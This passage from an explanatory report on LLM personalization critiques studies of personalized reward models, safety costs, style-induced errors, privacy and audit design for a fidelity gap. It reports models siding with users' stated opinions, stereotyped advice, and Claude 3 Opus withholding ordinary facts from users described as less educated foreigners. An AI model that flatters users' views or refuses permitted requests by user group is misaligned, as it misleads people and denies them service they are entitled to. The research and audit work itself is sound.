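The simulated users in these studies are much easier to learn from than people. For Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues scored eight answers to each prompt with ten reward models and gave each user a random weighting of the ten. With the setting they chose, a typical user has more than 99% of the weight on one reward model. The 100 users therefore have roughly ten distinct sets of preferences, and the 15 minority users may represent only one or two unusual reward models.

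The comparisons were also easy, since each paired the user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring of the eight. In DSP, a literary user wants literary answers to every question, but a real person might enjoy a poem about job hunting once and want a plain list the next time.

Simulated users are also perfectly consistent. Dong and colleagues estimate that people's consistency probably does not exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and some participants in the PRISM dataset gave very different scores to the same answer. Twenty examples would reveal less about a user's taste if the user's choices were inconsistent.

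Results for real people are less encouraging. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven personalized reward models on PRISM participants whom the models had not seen in training. None beat an ordinary shared model, though its lead was small. In the main test, with one choice per person, the shared model was right 77.9% of the time and the best personalized one 74.3%. With all the available test choices, the figures were 64.5% and 62.7%.

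Each of these participants made only about 14 choices, which may be too few to personalize from. Kang suggests that a lack of diversity among users could explain such disappointing results, but does not check whether PRISM meets the theorem's condition. Rezk and colleagues did not report results separately for users with minority preferences, so a personalized model could have served those users better while doing worse on average.

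### Whether better scores lead to better answers

A reward model helps users only if it improves what the generator writes. Zhao and colleagues did not generate any answers with PAFO, so the effect of its higher accuracy on users is unknown.

Rezk and colleagues tested this link for other reward models. They used *reward-guided decoding*, in which the generator proposes likely next words and the reward model's score helps choose among them, which avoids training a separate generator for each person. On the TL;DR summaries, they ranked the methods by reward accuracy and again by how often the guided generator's own scoring favored the summary a user had chosen. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

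They then had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured the word overlap with the titles the researchers had written. The table shows results with a generator of 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization or reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE, a personalized reward model | 65.6% | 46.0 |
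| Similar examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. Across all the methods, higher reward accuracy went with slightly lower overlap. Yet the shared reward model scored 99.9% of the titles written under its own guidance above unguided ones, so a developer who relied on that figure would think the problem was solved.

These results apply to guided decoding, and training the generator on the scores might work better. Word overlap with a single real title is also a narrow test.

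Putting the user's own examples in the prompt worked best for generators with at least 3 billion parameters. This method could suit users with uncommon preferences because it doesn't need training data from similar people. However, retrieval performed at about chance in tests by Dong and colleagues, which used an older model, Llama 2, to predict choices rather than write text.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected human judgments of personalized answers from five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received facts about real users, taken from their chat histories, that human annotators had judged relevant to the prompt. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. Reward models trained on such ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3.

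The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at just 0.325, so noise explains part of this weak result, but probably not all of it. At that level of agreement, a model that perfectly captured the annotators' shared opinion should correlate at about √0.325, or 0.57, with a single annotator's ratings.

The annotators were also rating answers personalized for other people, so they had to guess what a stranger would like, much as InstructGPT's contractors had guessed what customers wanted. Such guesses are likely to be least accurate for users with uncommon preferences, and a reward model trained on them could therefore repeat the problem that personalization is meant to solve.

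## What better service for every user can cost

Gârbacea calls personalization "a genuine Pareto improvement" because it would help users with minority preferences without making anyone else's results worse. As evidence, Gârbacea cites personalized models beating generic ones by 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark. But LaMP doesn't check whether a text is true, and a text that matches a user's style but gets facts wrong doesn't serve that user well.

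Whether any user ends up worse off also depends on the method. In Dong and colleagues' simulation of eight users, the learned user code predicted every user's choices at least as well as the ordinary reward model, which supports Gârbacea's claim. The few-shot group model served the minority user best but lowered accuracy for another user from 82% to 46%.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

Even a user whose tastes a model predicts better can lose in other ways. Dong and colleagues use the term *personalization tax* for damage to a model's general abilities. To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, trained it further on their preference datasets and tested it again. The damage was greatest with P-SOUPS, in which simulated users have opposite tastes:

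| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| One model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| User label | 70% | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Ordinary model, no personalization | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

Dong and colleagues report a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. But for the method with one model per user, the 20-point drop was in chat, and safety fell by 10 points and reasoning by 7. With the user label, safety fell by 22 points and reasoning by 30.

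But the ordinary model lost 22 and 26 points without any personalization. On all three datasets, separate models for each user kept more of their safety and reasoning ability than one model trained on everyone's choices, and on the Reddit summaries they lost nothing. Most of the "tax" therefore seems to come from further training on narrow or contradictory preference data. Adding safety and reasoning examples to that training might prevent some of the damage, though the study did not test this. The study also doesn't report results by user, so we don't know whether the people who gain most from personalization also lose the most safety.

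### Correct answers in the user's preferred style

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots stay correct when they adapt to a user. Its test, PERG, has about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and common sense. Each comes with a preference about presentation, such as "I prefer straightforward and concise responses," which should not change the correct answer.

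The *breakage rate* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. It was 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. When the researchers added five irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for vegan skincare, most models made about as many factual errors as before but overlooked the relevant preference more often.

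The breakage rate overstates the net cost because it leaves out questions that a model gets right only with the preference. Okite and colleagues also report how many answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, as a share of the questions a model got right at least once. For GPT-4.1, this share was above 8%. For every 100 questions it got right without a preference, it lost about 5, so it must have gained at least 3, for a net loss of at most about 2.

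On the questions about misconceptions, models made more errors for users who wanted context or practical examples than for users who wanted clear, concise answers. On harder problems, a request for brevity could make a model skip necessary steps. A harmless difference in taste can therefore create a fidelity gap, where two people who ask the same question get answers of different accuracy.

Okite and colleagues reduced the errors by having the model answer without seeing the preference and then edit its answer to fit. For Llama 70B, this lowered the breakage rate from 5.6% to about 1%. The share of questions on which it either broke a correct answer or ignored the preference fell less, from 9.0% to 6.5%. These figures imply that correct answers in the wrong style rose from about 3% to 5%. The fix also requires a second model call for every answer.

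### What profiles and memories change

Chatbots with a memory store more about their users than the style they prefer. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories of earlier chats, and with both. The profiles covered ten traits, such as age, health and profession.

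The study scored three things from 0 to 100. The first row of the table shows the score for leaving out irrelevant personal details, the second shows the share of useful options a model included when asked for advice, and the third shows the score for staying balanced instead of siding with the user.

| Average score | No information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
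| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Staying balanced | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both kinds of information, the average scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and about 61.7 points, but models differed widely. With both, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for leaving out irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku compared it to crime statistics.

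Some of these drops are less alarming than they look. A model that knows nothing about a user can't mention their job, so its score for leaving out personal details will almost certainly be near 100. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy on standard test questions by at most 4.3%. Shorter lists also score lower for useful options, even though personalization is partly meant to pick out a few suitable ones.

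Leaving out options is a bigger problem when it follows stereotypes. When asked about side income, models steered young users toward online surveys and women toward handicrafts, and they suggested consulting less often to people in poor health. This analysis used one question and 50 simulated users. With 42 options tested for each trait, about two per trait would look significant by chance, so the individual differences need confirmation.

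The evidence that models side with users is stronger. When the researchers reversed the opinion in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the other side. Someone's dislike of a school of philosophy doesn't show whether they want to hear it criticized.

A company might not notice this from its ratings. People rated the usefulness of the advice 4.6 out of 5 when it was generated without user information and 4.3 when it was generated with both kinds, although the share of useful options had halved. The omissions may have mattered little to them, but someone who sees only one list can't easily tell what it left out.

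Asking models to first consider whether the personal information was needed raised Claude Haiku's score for leaving out irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but raised its score for the range of options only from 30.6 to 38.9.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on difficult exam questions. Most became less accurate when the user stated a wrong answer, but giving them personal information about the user did not consistently make them agree more often. The risk that personalization increases agreement may be greater for questions of opinion, where there is no answer key to check the user's view against.

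### What users have to give

A service needs information about people to adapt to them, but sharing it doesn't guarantee them a better result. For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans in April and May 2025. They also had 800 people put 13 standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts with personalization turned on. In the survey, 66% wanted a personalized answer about what to make for dinner, compared with 21% for a question about Python code. Yet when 387 users asked ChatGPT to recommend cuisines, it suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of them and Ethiopian to only four.

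The researchers describe a double bind for marginalized groups, who risk being stereotyped if a chatbot uses their identity and getting generic answers if it doesn't. They also found that people offered an extra $0.40 were twice as likely to upload their chatbot's saved memories. They see this as an example of people giving up privacy they say they value. People who agree to share data may therefore not have weighed the loss of privacy carefully, so their consent is weak evidence that the loss is acceptable.

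Sharing information also takes time. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The initial survey, which supplied the personal information for one version of the chatbot, took a median of 26 minutes. Repeated use, not personalization, was the main reason people changed their views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. The researchers did not invite back 82 people whose survey answers were too sparse or uniform to make a good profile. A commercial service would still have to serve such people, probably with generic answers.

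People with uncommon preferences may have to reveal more about themselves than others do, because a service can guess common tastes from other customers' data. Gârbacea warns that models can also infer sensitive facts, such as health or sexual orientation, from preferences that look harmless.

When personalization fails, the user has to correct it, for example by rewording a portrait request, replacing a regional word or recording more audio for a voice clone. This extra work falls on people who are far from the model's default, many of them from minority groups.

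### Counting attempts and effort

Auditors could treat this work as part of fidelity. This is a suggestion, not an established method. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

average number of attempts until success = 1 / p

Suppose that a model gets one user's request right 80% of the time and another's 40% of the time:

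| | Better-served user | Worse-served user |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 80% | 40% |
| Success within five attempts | Over 99% | 92% |
| Average attempts until success | 1.25 | 2.5 |

An audit that allowed five attempts would find a gap of about 8 points instead of 40, although the second user had to do twice the work. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that gets a request wrong once may keep getting it wrong. Auditors should therefore measure success after each attempt instead of calculating it from the first. They should also count people who give up as failures, because measuring only those who eventually succeed would leave the worst-served users out of the results.

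Counting attempts alone can make the more tiring method look easier, because some attempts take more effort than others. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people adjusted the style of a text by rewriting prompts or by moving sliders. They made a median of 3.5 changes with prompts and 4.5 with sliders, but rated the effort 6 out of 7 with prompts and only 2 with sliders.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision users generally completed computer tasks in similar ways to sighted users, but that the effort required could differ substantially. Effort also varied more among the blind and low-vision users, so a group average could hide the people who struggled most.

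Better models can reduce the work users have to do. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a user will respond, so that it can fix problems before the user points them out. This reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding tasks and 17% in writing tasks. However, the count leaves out conversations that ended after the model's first answer, so it doesn't capture any increase in the number of people satisfied immediately.

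A useful audit would report success rates on the first attempt and after a fixed number of attempts, along with the total time spent, including setup. It should list the personal data required separately, because there is no obvious way to convert lost privacy into minutes.

### Requests that a model should not fully meet

A perfectly faithful model would also carry out harmful requests. Someone could ask it to clone a stranger's voice to commit fraud, and a closer likeness would do more harm. Refusing such a request lowers fidelity for a good reason, even if it makes the model less directly aligned with the user.

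Gârbacea proposes sorting a model's behavior into three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or emotional topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, protection of other people |

The reasoning is that style mainly affects the user, while misinformation and dangerous content can affect others. This is a sensible starting point, but the categories overlap. Okite and colleagues found that style preferences about length and detail can change whether an answer is correct, so a developer who lets users choose a style still has to check accuracy for each one.

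Requests that could harm only the user are harder. An adult may be entitled to take a risk that a chatbot would advise against, and a refusal puts the developer's judgment above theirs. But a faithful answer may endanger someone with an eating disorder who asks how to lose weight quickly. The model could decline to give a crash diet and still offer safer help. An auditor could give such an answer partial credit for fidelity and assess its safety separately.

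### Measuring the gap among permitted requests

To avoid counting justified refusals as poor service, an auditor can limit the measurement of fidelity to requests the model is supposed to fulfill. The auditor needs to write the rules for which requests are permitted before seeing any outputs, and people who don't know who made each request then apply them. These reviewers should see a personal fact only if it matters under the rules, such as an eating disorder when the question is about dieting. Race, dialect and education should not change whether a request for ordinary information is permitted.

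For each group, the auditor then calculates

fidelity on permitted requests = share answered × average fidelity of the answers

A refusal counts as zero fidelity. Suppose two groups each make 100 requests. The rules permit 80 of group A's and 60 of group B's, and the model correctly refuses the rest. It also wrongly refuses 4 permitted requests from group A and 12 from group B. The answers it gives average 90% fidelity for each group.

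| Requests included | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered requests only | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| All requests | 68.4% | 43.2% | 25.2 points |
| Permitted requests only | 85.5% | 72% | 13.5 points |

Looking only at answered requests leaves out wrongful refusals, while including every request counts justified refusals against the model. The last row avoids both mistakes if the two groups' permitted requests are about equally difficult. Sending the same requests on behalf of both groups ensures that they are.

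Safety rules can't justify a model answering a permitted request from one user and refusing the same request from another. Claude 3 Opus did this when it withheld ordinary facts from users described as less educated foreigners. Such a refusal counts toward the fidelity gap even if the developer meant it as a precaution.

The opposite failure, in which a model fulfills forbidden requests more often for one group, needs a separate safety measure. If an auditor counted those answers as good service, a model that endangered a group's members could appear to serve them better.

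A company that writes the rules on which requests are allowed could shrink its measured gap by forbidding requests that the model handles badly, or that mostly come from users it serves poorly. Publishing the rules and having outsiders classify a sample of requests would make this harder. When the classifiers disagree about some requests, the auditor can calculate the gap with and without them to show how much the result depends on borderline cases.
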